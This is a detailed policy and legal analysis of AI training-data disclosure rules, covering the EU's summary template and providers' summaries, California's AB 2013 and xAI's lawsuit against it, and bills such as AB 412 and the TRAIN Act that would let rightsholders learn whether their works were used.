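These grades come from a group that wants more disclosure, and the AI Office may judge the same documents less strictly. But some of the faults are easy to confirm. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without identifying the version. New versions come out regularly, so a website owner who finds her pages in one version cannot tell whether the provider used that version. Mistral had not named its crawler,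 which made the crawler harder for website owners to detect or block.

### Claude Opus 5 and Apertus compared

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) follows the template closely and comes near the Swiss summary for Apertus on presentation and general information. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives it transparency scores of 85.2% for the document as a whole and 71.1% for general information, compared with 87.0% and 74.6% for Apertus. But Anthropic's overall grades are C and D+, compared with A and A+ for Apertus, so the difference must come mainly from the sections on data sources and data processing.

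Apertus scored 100% for both transparency and usefulness on public datasets. In its own section on public datasets, Anthropic named Common Crawl and then referred to "specialized datasets available through platforms like GitHub and HuggingFace", which host a vast number of datasets. Anthropic may have had no other datasets above the 3% threshold, but it did not say so.

Anthropic named its scraping crawler, ClaudeBot, and gave a collection period of March 2024 to July 2026. The illustrator could use both to search her logs. The template also requires a list of domain names, but Anthropic gave categories, such as technical documentation and maths sites, and added that the data includes sites ending in .com, .org and .net, which make up a large part of the web. Apertus had a better reason for not giving a list. The researchers treated usefulness as not applicable in its scraping section, which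 indicates that the project reported no crawling of its own.

Some of Anthropic's other answers are more informative. It disclosed that it may train on chats and coding sessions when users allow it or send feedback, and on data from employees' use of internal models. It also stated that some data came from "acquired physical texts", but did not identify the books or documents. For synthetic data, the template requires providers to name the models they used that are on the market. Anthropic described only the kinds of models it had used, such as speech-to-text models.

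The template was easier to complete for Apertus because its developers relied on public datasets and had few private sources to protect. Several of its perfect section scores reflect clear statements that a section did not apply. Anthropic had to cover licences, private datasets, users and a crawler. It could reasonably give less detail about the licences and private datasets, because the template allows that, but the template makes no such allowance for crawled domain names.

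OpenAI left the same gap for GPT-5.5, listing categories such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. It did name GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data. The template offers only "yes" and "no" on licensing. OpenAI added a box marked "Other" and explained that its partnerships may include access to archives.

OpenAI's answers about user data are confusing. It answered "no" to whether it had trained on interactions with the AI model, and "yes" to whether it had used data from its other products, among which it listed ChatGPT. Both answers could be correct if "the AI model" means GPT-5.5 itself, which had no public users before its release. But a ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not used data from ChatGPT.

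OpenAI also applied the summary to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The template lets models share a summary only if the content is identical for all of them and the summary names each one. OpenAI could not have known in July what data it would add to a release in November.

The summaries help downstream providers little more than they help copyright owners. For example, a company building a tutoring app for Romanian schools might want to know whether a model was trained on enough Romanian. OpenAI reported "substantial representation across EU official languages", while Anthropic listed several languages but not Romanian. Neither gave amounts, and the template does not require them. The company would learn more by testing the model, though tests would not show whether a lack of data had caused any mistakes.

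### Too little detail or too much?

The European Federation of Journalists complains that the template reveals only the top 10% of scraped domains and lets companies avoid their obligations by invoking trade secrets. The first point is correct, and it matters most to people with small websites. The second is overstated, because the template reduces the required detail to protect trade secrets but does not let a provider skip the domain list on that ground. Anthropic and OpenAI gave categories instead of names in that field and did not mention trade secrets there.

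Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objects to the broad size ranges. The organisation had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. These would help the maker of the Romanian app, but providers have a strong case for keeping exact proportions secret. Rounded shares for each official EU language would meet most of the need with much less harm to the provider.

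A more basic criticism is that a list of data sources leaves out how a company made its choices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these laws will not create accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind AI systems stay hidden. Two providers could scrape the same 2 million sites and end up with very different data because they applied different filters, yet their domain lists might look much alike. The public interest in knowing about these choices conflicts directly with providers' strongest trade-secret claim, and the Commission chose to protect trade secrets.

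Providers argue first that the information is valuable. Reuters' *Analysis-EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) called training data one of the industry's "most closely guarded secrets". Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model* says developers had become increasingly reluctant to disclose it. A comment published by the law firm Pinsent Masons adds that preparing a summary takes staff and money, and warns against using the template to demand too much detail.

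Cost is a weak objection to the domain list. A crawler needs the address of each site it visits, so a provider with decent records can count the content from each site and sort the results. Small projects with far less money have completed the form, although those that did no crawling did not have to do this count.

Secrecy is a better objection, but it could justify withholding only some of the 200,000 names. A list could reveal obscure sites that a team spent months finding, such as a few hundred with excellent material in Korean mathematics. A well-known site's absence might also hint at what the provider filtered out. But most of the largest websites are obvious to any competitor, and the template does not require the provider to state how much it took from each.

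Providers may also fear lawsuits. The AI Accountability Lab points out that Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. A published list that included Reddit's address would have been useful evidence. But one purpose of the summary is to help people enforce their rights, so fear of lawsuits cannot be a good reason to leave the field empty.

The newspaper therefore needs the AI Office to insist on the list that the template already requires. That would not help the illustrator, who needs a change to the rules. The most promising change would be to make the voluntary request procedure binding. Anyone who proved that they controlled a domain could ask whether the provider had used it, and the provider would have to answer yes or no within a set time. Each owner would learn only about their own site, so a competitor would find it very hard to reconstruct the full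 list. The Commission has said it will review the template where necessary in light of experience.

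## California's training-data law and xAI's lawsuit against it

California also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Its law, AB 2013, lists twelve topics but provides no template and doesn't specify how much to write about each. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. The company argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without payment, forces it to speak against its will and is too vague to follow. In March, a district judge refused to suspend the law, and a federal appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November.

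### Who must publish a summary

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It covers anyone who builds a generative AI system for public use in California, or substantially modifies one, whether or not they charge for it. The act has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

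A developer must post the summary on its website before releasing a system or a substantial update to one. An update is substantial if it materially changes what the system does or how well it performs, which can include fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model for a tutoring app could therefore need its own summary in California, although in the EU most fine-tuning does not make a company a provider.

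The act also covers systems released as far back as 1 January 2022. xAI complains that this includes models that few people still use, and that assembling the records costs more for older models.

AB 2013 exempts three kinds of system: those used solely for security and integrity, those used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security or defence systems available only to a federal body. It has no exemption for trade secrets. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety frameworks, but under AB 2013 a developer that considers an answer secret can only word it more vaguely and hope the state accepts it.

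AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. The attorney general would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, according to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta cited the Unfair Competition Law when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce AB 2013. As of January 2026, the attorney general had issued no guidance on how detailed a training-data summary must be.

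### The twelve topics

Judge Jesus Bernal's order of 4 March 2026 lists the twelve topics, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the order at length. The table compares the topics with the objections in xAI's request to suspend the law, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

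| | What the summary must cover | Would the answer reveal a trade secret, according to xAI? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sources or owners of the datasets | Yes |
| 2 | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose | Yes |
| 3 | The number of data points, which may be a range or an estimate | Yes |
| 4 | The types of data points | Yes |
| 5 | Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
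| 6 | Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets | Yes |
| 7 | Whether they include personal information | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
| 8 | Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
| 9 | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |
| 10 | When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues | No specific objection |
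| 11 | When the developer first used the datasets | No specific objection |
| 12 | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Only if "yes" or "no" is not enough |

xAI's real dispute is therefore about five topics. One of them, whether the company bought or licensed its data, is also a question that a developer could answer with "yes" or "no".

Many of the topics in AB 2013 resemble fields in the EU template, but only the template specifies how much detail to give. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose "sources or owners", which could mean a list of 200,000 domain names or just the words "public websites".

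### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all describe their data sources in terms about as general as "public websites". OpenAI lists public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Sokhansanj describes Anthropic's summary as high-level and general too, though less so than OpenAI's.

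OpenAI reports that it began collecting data around 2018, but it groups the data across its systems, so readers cannot tell from the date what went into any one model. An illustrator who put her drawings online in 2020 would learn little more than that OpenAI was already collecting data by then.

The disclosures are only slightly clearer about licensing. Rightsholders can learn from OpenAI's mention of partnerships that it has agreements with some suppliers, but not which ones. A category such as xAI's "third-party material" could include purchased archives, licensed archives and free downloads.

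Anthropic and OpenAI have since disclosed more in their EU summaries. xAI has also published EU summaries, and the information in them can no longer be a secret in California.

xAI posted its California summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It describes the summary as a precaution and says that it reveals no trade secrets. Its fear is that California will find the summary inadequate and demand more. That is a reasonable fear, given the wording of the act, but it means that xAI is challenging a demand that the state has not yet made.

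### Why the judge refused to suspend the law

xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped California from enforcing the act against it until the case was over. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that a court cannot repair later, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour it. The first condition decided this case.

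Judge Bernal accepted that xAI had standing to sue because the law threatened it with enough harm, but found that the company had not identified its secrets specifically. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

xAI could have done better without giving anything away. Courts routinely let companies file confidential evidence under seal, so it could have shown the judge two or three sources that its rivals did not use and explained which of the twelve topics would expose them. Its motion relies instead on an invented example. Many developers training a model on legal texts would use the websites of the courts, it suggests, but fewer would think of Justia, a free legal website, or the Government Publishing Office.

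### Does a summary take xAI's property?

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. xAI applies it to AB 2013 as follows:

1. The sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are trade secrets.
2. Trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause.
3. AB 2013 forces xAI to publish these details.
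4. Publication destroys a trade secret, so the state has taken the property.
5. California offers no compensation, so it may not enforce the act against xAI.

The second premise has been good law since the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had given the federal government test data on its pesticides to get permission to sell them, and it challenged a law that let the government disclose some of the data and use it in considering rivals' applications. The Court held that trade secrets are property, but that whether the government had taken them depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality to companies that marked their data as secret, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Disclosing data submitted later was not a taking, because Monsanto knew the rules and submitted the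 data anyway. The Court also rejected the claim for data from before 1972, when the law did not guarantee confidentiality.

The first premise is partly right. xAI limits its staff's access to the datasets, makes employees sign confidentiality agreements and runs security tests, so it has probably taken the reasonable measures that the definition of a trade secret requires. An unusual source could also be valuable to a rival. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. That somewhat misdescribes the claim, because xAI's choice of photographs can be secret even if xAI doesn't own them.

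xAI also cites copyright cases in which judges ordered the parties to keep AI training data confidential. Those orders protect much more detailed material that a developer hands to its opponent, such as the datasets themselves, so they are weak evidence that a general description of the same data is a secret.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary". A developer could write "court decisions and legal reference works from public websites" without naming Justia. At the February hearing, xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients, and a food label lists ingredients such as wheat flour without giving the farm, the quantity in grams or the oven temperature.

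Whether publication takes property, the fourth premise, depends on which kind of taking the court considers.

#### An outright taking

In an outright (*per se*) taking, the government seizes property or gives other people access to it, and must pay the owner however good its reasons. The main modern case is *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land, because the farmers lost the right to keep others out. xAI argues that this right is the whole value of a trade secret, and that publication permanently ends it.

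The comparison has some force, because publishing a trade secret does more damage to it than a visitor does to a field. But in *Monsanto*, which also involved trade secrets, the Supreme Court did not treat disclosure as an automatic taking. It considered what the company could reasonably have expected. A lower court would have to explain why *Cedar Point*, a case about land, changed that approach.

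#### A regulatory taking

A regulatory taking happens when the government leaves the property with its owner but restricts its use so heavily that fairness requires payment. The test comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Supreme Court weighed three factors and found no taking.

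The court also asks whether the law upset expectations that the owner reasonably relied on when it invested. xAI began work on its models in early 2023. Legislators introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and Newsom signed it that September. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before he signed it, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 in February and July 2025. Under the logic of *Monsanto*, xAI's argument is much better for the first two models than for the later two, which it released in California knowing that it would have to describe their data. But some of the later models' data may be older than the law, which makes this distinction less clear.

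Even for Grok-1, xAI lacks the kind of promise Monsanto had. Trade-secret law protects a company against theft and breach of confidence but does not guarantee that the state will never require disclosure. But xAI can argue that AI companies in 2023 had less reason to expect disclosure rules than, say, drugmakers, which have been closely regulated for decades.

**Economic impact.** xAI would keep its datasets and could go on using them, so it would lose only whatever advantage came from secrecy. That loss looks small if xAI has to publish only a general summary. The act lets developers give the number of data points as a range, and a rival could not make use of a figure like "over a trillion". The loss could be considerable if California required a list of every source. xAI cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on disclosing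 the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. Those lists would have made it much easier for a competitor to copy a product, which a few broad categories of training data would not do.

xAI's best argument concerns the character of the government's action. AB 2013 requires every developer to publish its answers and provides no way to mark any of them confidential. xAI contrasts it with an Oregon law on drug prices, which the same appeals court upheld in 2025 in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Under the Oregon law, drugmakers report to the state, which may publish their trade secrets only if doing so is in the public interest, according to PYMNTS. California can respond that it needed this protection less because it did not ask for the detailed figures that Oregon collects.

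A court that found a taking would not necessarily block the law. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court said that an owner who can sue for compensation afterwards should normally do that instead of seeking to block the government's action. xAI replies that AB 2013 includes no means of paying compensation, but that does not settle whether xAI could claim it under other law.

### Does the law compel speech?

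The First Amendment protects both speaking and staying silent, about facts as well as opinions. But companies often have to publish facts, such as the alcohol content of beer or the side effects of medicines. Courts use three main tests to decide when a state may require such disclosures.

| Test | What the state must show | How hard it is to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | Very hard; most laws fail |
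| *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Depends on the evidence |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The information is purely factual and uncontroversial, the rule is reasonably related to a substantial interest, and it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | Fairly easy for ordinary product facts |

*Central Hudson* concerned a New York ban on advertising that encouraged people to use electricity. In *Zauderer*, a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Both tests apply only to commercial speech, so California has to show that a training-data summary is commercial speech.

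#### xAI's case for strict scrutiny

xAI argues that AB 2013 makes it speak on a particular subject, which is normally enough for strict scrutiny. It also argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. A summary of training data does not ask anyone to buy anything.

xAI's main precedent on speech is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), another case brought by one of Musk's companies. California had required large social media companies to report on how they moderated content, and the Ninth Circuit held that X Corp. was likely to win its challenge. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST, 2026), a nonprofit that supports California in the xAI case, points out that platforms had to explain whether and how they moderated categories of content chosen by the state, which would have revealed their opinions on heated political questions.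 AB 2013, by contrast, requires developers to disclose where their data came from and how much of it there is.

This distinction works well for ten of the twelve topics. The other two require a developer to explain how the datasets further the system's purpose and why it cleaned them. LASST sees no controversy in either. That is usually right, since a developer can write that it removed duplicates to improve quality. But a developer that had removed extremist websites, or added text to make its model politically balanced, might have to choose between a bland answer and a contentious one.

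xAI also accuses the state of discriminating by viewpoint. It notes that the act exempts systems for security, aviation and defence, and that a legislative analysis mentions data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Sokhansanj considers the argument about exemptions weak, because a system's use is not a viewpoint. Bernal rejected the argument about bias. The quoted words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and not from any legislator, and nothing in the act tells developers what data to use.

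#### The test that the judge applied

Bernal's order applies the *Central Hudson* test, but commentators disagree about which test the judge used. LASST's brief, for example, refers to a "*Zauderer* framework on which the district court relied". Bernal first concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they give potential users information about a model. The judge was inclined to think that AB 2013 met *Zauderer*'s conditions, but noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used that test outside cases of misleading advertising. Part of the confusion may come from a passage in which Bernal attributes the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, even though xAI's motion had asked for strict scrutiny.

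Under *Central Hudson*, California had to show that the summaries are useful and not excessive. xAI argued that consumers care how a model performs, not what went into it, and that it already reports performance in its model cards. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. Someone seeking medical advice from a chatbot, for instance, might want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data.

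But Judge Bernal left the question open. "Consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a sufficient interest, and later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use or that the law requires more than necessary. He therefore found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning its speech claim, but not a likelihood.

LASST gives better examples of how people might use the information. Parents may want to avoid a chatbot whose developer used a dataset known to contain images of child abuse. A business that buys AI for a regulated industry may want to know if the product could expose it to liability. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports a group of researchers' warning that undisclosed data can hide "benchmark contamination", meaning that a test's questions were in the model's training data. This answers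 xAI's point about model cards, because a contaminated score is a poor measure of performance.

The summaries posted so far would help with almost none of this. Neither a parent nor a researcher looking for test questions can identify a dataset from the phrase "public internet data". If California says that such summaries are good enough, it weakens xAI's trade-secret claim but also its own claim that the law helps consumers. Requiring the names of datasets would make the summaries useful but strengthen xAI's claim. California could probably resolve this conflict by requiring names where they are already public, such as those of well-known free datasets, and categories elsewhere, much as the EU template does.

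### Is the law too vague?

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they like. Courts are stricter when speech is involved. xAI raises four problems:

- The act does not define "dataset" or "data point". A dataset could be each collection that a developer downloads, or everything on the public internet taken together.
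- It does not say how high-level a "high-level summary" should be. xAI claims that it cannot tell whether to write 100 words or 100 pages.
- The summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them, so a developer that covers all twelve might still have left something out.
- One passage refers to data used to "train" a system and another to data used in its "development", which could include datasets that the developer considered and rejected.

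Judge Bernal was not persuaded, reasoning that the twelve topics explain what a high-level summary should contain and that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. The Ninth Circuit has accepted some laws that list no factors, so an incomplete list was probably clear enough. Bernal took the point about "train" and "development" more seriously, and said that resolving it would require evidence of how legislators and the industry used the words.

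The question of detail deserved more attention than it got. The law lists the subjects a developer must cover but doesn't specify how much to write about each. xAI has a trade-secret case if it must list 200,000 names, but not if it can simply write "public websites." The attorney general could settle most of this with a page of guidance, for example by confirming that OpenAI's summary is acceptable or by giving a sample answer for each topic.

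xAI's arguments about vagueness and secrecy also pull in opposite directions. It says that nobody can tell how much detail the act requires, and that the act requires enough detail to destroy its secrets. Lawyers may argue in the alternative, and an unclear law could frighten a cautious company into saying too much. But xAI was not frightened into it. It posted a summary that, by its own account, reveals no secrets, and there is no sign that California has objected.

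### The appeal

Both sides filed their briefs with the Ninth Circuit between May and September 2026. xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It mainly objected to how Bernal had handled the burden of proof, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). xAI argued that consumer curiosity was the only interest California had put forward, and that Bernal had refused the injunction because the state might later prove a better one.

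This is a fair criticism if *Central Hudson* applies, because that test requires the state to justify the law. But a company that wants an injunction before trial also has to show that it will probably win, and Bernal had little evidence from either side.

According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers choose between models. The state added that xAI had still not named a specific secret that the law would make it publish. In its last brief, in September, xAI answered that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

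In its July brief, filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, LASST asks the court to apply the *Zauderer* test. It cites a 2019 decision in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule requiring Berkeley shops to give customers information about mobile phone radiation. The court held that a state may require factual disclosures even when nobody has been misled. That decision is an obstacle for xAI and a good answer to Bernal's hesitation about *Zauderer*, because a three-judge panel normally has to follow earlier Ninth Circuit rulings.

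Other groups supported California for different reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, argued in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that courts should relax their review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, stressed that the disclosures could help identify market concentration as well as bias and copyright problems.

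At the hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is hard because a state that may require any fact that might interest a buyer could ask for a developer's filtering rules or the salaries of the people who rate its model's answers. The *Zauderer* test sets some limits by requiring that the facts relate to a substantial interest and that the burden not be undue. But the question is harder for this law than for a food label with a fixed list of nutrients, because the law's phrase "not limited to" suggests that California has not decided where to stop.

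The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the district court case until it does, and developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime.

### Two other disclosure cases

Nine days before the hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California laws that require companies to publish information about climate change. It reached different conclusions about different parts of them, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains:

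| What large companies must disclose | Ruling of 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases from sources they own or control | California may enforce the rule |
| Greenhouse gases from the energy they buy | California may enforce the rule |
| Other indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers | Likely violates the First Amendment |
| Financial risks that climate change poses to them | Likely violates the First Amendment |

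The ruling bears on xAI's case because it comes from the same court and concerns the same constitutional question. It doesn't decide the case, since a summary of training data is a different kind of disclosure, but both sides can use the result. The rules that survived require a company to disclose measurable facts about its own operations, while the others require it to estimate what other companies emit or to judge an uncertain future. If that difference explains the ruling, most of AB 2013 looks safe, because the size of a dataset and the dates of collection are facts about the developer's own product.

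A few of the required disclosures are less straightforward. Whether a dataset contains copyrighted work can be a difficult legal question about other people's rights, particularly for a collection of web pages, and a developer in the middle of a copyright lawsuit would rather not answer it. Describing purposes, as two of the topics require, also takes some judgement. The court was willing to divide a disclosure law in the climate ruling, so it could block such topics and leave the others in force.

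The second case is *Stolfi*, about drug prices in Oregon. Bernal relied on it to support the view that companies' compulsory reports can be commercial speech, and both sides cite it. The drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, now named *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's page on the case (2026), they ask which speech test applies to reporting duties, and whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have reasonable expectations about their trade secrets at all. In June the Court asked the federal government for its views, as Moreno (2026) reports in *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*. If the Court takes the case, it could replace much of the law that the Ninth Circuit is now applying to xAI.

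### What each result would mean

An injunction would protect only xAI at first, because the company challenged the law mainly as it applies to its own models. The court's reasoning would bind federal district judges in California and eight other western states, so it would matter more than the injunction.

| Possible result | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| California wins under *Zauderer* | Stays in force, and xAI's speech claim becomes very hard to win | Strong protection for laws that require plain facts |
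| California wins under *Central Hudson* | Stays in force for now; xAI can try again with more evidence | States need evidence that each disclosure is useful |
| xAI wins under strict scrutiny | California probably cannot enforce it | Serious risk to laws far beyond AI |
| xAI wins on takings | California would have to pay, add an exemption or accept vaguer answers | Less risk to laws that let companies redact secrets |
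| xAI wins on vagueness | Legislators could rewrite it with definitions | Little risk to laws with precise terms |
| The court divides the law | Some topics fall and the rest stay | A guide to which facts a state may ask for |

A ruling that strict scrutiny applies would have the widest effect. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that such a ruling could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also points out that intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing, and that lawsuits can delay a law even if the state eventually wins.

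Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at LASST, expects the courts to favour California, and a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined LASST's brief, put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". Both are on California's side, but the Berkeley decision and xAI's failure to name a secret support their predictions. The court could also rule for California on that failure alone and leave the larger constitutional questions for a company that brings better evidence.

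Even a clear win under *Zauderer* would not fully protect the laws on safety frameworks. A developer's account of how it decides that a risk is acceptable contains judgements as well as facts, and a company could argue that those judgements are closer to the opinions in *X Corp.* than to a list of ingredients. The redaction rules in those laws would not answer that argument, because they protect a company's secrets but do not let it decline to state its judgements.

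## Proposals to make developers disclose individual works

xAI objects that even a general summary of training data reveals too much. Many authors, artists and publishers object that it reveals too little, because it cannot tell them whether a developer used a particular book, song or photograph. A California bill, a bill in the US Congress and a resolution of the European Parliament would each give them that answer. None of the three was law in December 2026.

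### Why rightsholders ask about particular works

People license and sue over particular works. The music industry wants to require developers to get permission before training, but Complete Music Update's *New AI transparency proposal in US Congress* points out that this helps only owners who know which works a company used.

In the US, the usual way for copyright owners to find out whether a developer trained a model on their work is to sue. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the California bill, calls this "simply out of the question for many artists". Without direct evidence of copying, an owner must show that the developer had access to the work, for example because it was widely distributed. This is hardest for little-known artists, who can't point to sales figures as a bestselling novelist can. An obscure illustrator who sees an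 AI picture much like her own can't tell whether her work was copied or the likeness is a coincidence.

Knowing that a developer used a work can be worth money to its owner. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training a model on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, which the committee's analysis put at around $3,000 for each author. Other judges have ruled for Meta, on the evidence in that case, and against Ross Intelligence, which had used a legal publisher's summaries to build a competing product. So an owner who learns that a developer used her work may still not know whether the use was lawful, and may also need to find out where the developer got its copy.

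### One photographer and three designs

Suppose a photographer has 2,000 pictures on her website and has registered 1,500 of them in batches with the US Copyright Office. Her server logs show visits from a developer's crawler, so she suspects that the developer trained a model on her work.

| | California's AB 412 | Federal TRAIN Act | European Parliament's resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she must show | Her identity and her registration numbers | A sworn statement that she believes the developer used her work | Nothing, if the intermediary can identify her |
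| What she gets back | A list of her registered pictures that the developer found in its data | Copies of her pictures from the training data, or records that identify them | A notice from a trusted intermediary |
| Who pays | The developer, for the search | She pays to prepare the request, the developer for the search | Not settled, but the provider pays her reasonable legal costs if she wins in court |
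| If the developer does not answer | She can sue for $1,000 a day | A court can enforce the request and presume that the developer copied her work | A court presumes that the provider used her work |
| Status in December 2026 | Stopped in committee | Introduced in both houses, not passed | Adopted, but not binding |

#### California's AB 412

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412 in February 2025, with the backing of concept artists, voice actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Mullin (2025), in *California's A.B. 412*, described an early version that would have made developers track and disclose every registered work they used. In June 2026 the state Senate's privacy committee responded to technical objections by rewriting the bill so that developers would only have had to answer requests.

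The final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2025), would have required each developer to put a request form on its website. A photographer using the form would have given her registration numbers and any other details the developer reasonably needed. The developer could not have demanded copies good enough to train on, but it could perhaps have asked for thumbnails. It would then have had 30 days to search its datasets and send her a list of matches.

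The search had to find altered copies as well as exact ones, using "approximate content fingerprints" where appropriate. In a simple version of this method, a program shrinks a picture to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and records whether each is lighter or darker than average, giving a string of 64 ones and zeros. A resized copy's string usually differs from the original's in only a few places. The bill also covered cropped pictures and excerpts, which need more elaborate methods.

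If the developer ignored her, each day after the 30-day deadline would have been a separate violation, for which she could have claimed $1,000 or her actual losses, whichever was greater. But she had to give 30 days' notice before suing, and the developer would have owed nothing if it answered in that time. It could therefore have ignored every request until a notice arrived. If it ignored the notice too, and a court ruled 200 days after her request, she could have claimed $1,000 for each of the 170 days after the deadline, or $170,000 in total.

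The bill had two larger gaps. It did not cover her 500 unregistered pictures. It also applied only to datasets and records the developer still had, and did not require developers to keep them, so a company that had deleted its training data could truthfully have reported no matches.

The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16, and two Senate committees approved it, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*. The appropriations committee then held it back on 13 August 2026. The legislative session has since ended, as WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports, so supporters would need a new bill.

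#### The TRAIN Act

Four U.S. senators, two from each party, introduced the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act. It would let a copyright owner get a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, without first filing a lawsuit. The sponsors modelled it on an existing procedure for internet piracy, according to Senator Welch's office (*Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025*, 2025).

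The photographer would file a draft subpoena with the clerk of any federal district court. She would swear that she believed in good faith that the developer had trained on her work, and that she would use the records only to protect her rights. The crawler's visits would help support her belief. If the papers were in order, the clerk would issue the subpoena without a judge weighing the evidence. A court could penalise her if she made the request in bad faith.

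The developer would have to respond "expeditiously", but the bill sets no deadline in days. The bill does not require registration, so the photographer could ask about all 2,000 pictures, though she would generally have to register a picture before suing over it. A copy from the developer's files might also show where the developer got the picture, which AB 412 would not have required its list to show. She could not show the records to anyone else without authorisation or consent, which could make it harder for photographers to compare answers and sue together.

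If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied her work unless it proved otherwise. She would not have to prove this herself, but the developer could still argue that the copying was fair use.

The House version of the TRAIN Act followed in January 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House believes training on copyrighted works is lawful and wants Congress to leave the question to the courts. The bill would do that, since it deals only with access to evidence. But the Justice Department backed OpenAI in a copyright case in September, so the administration may not welcome a law that helps people sue. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

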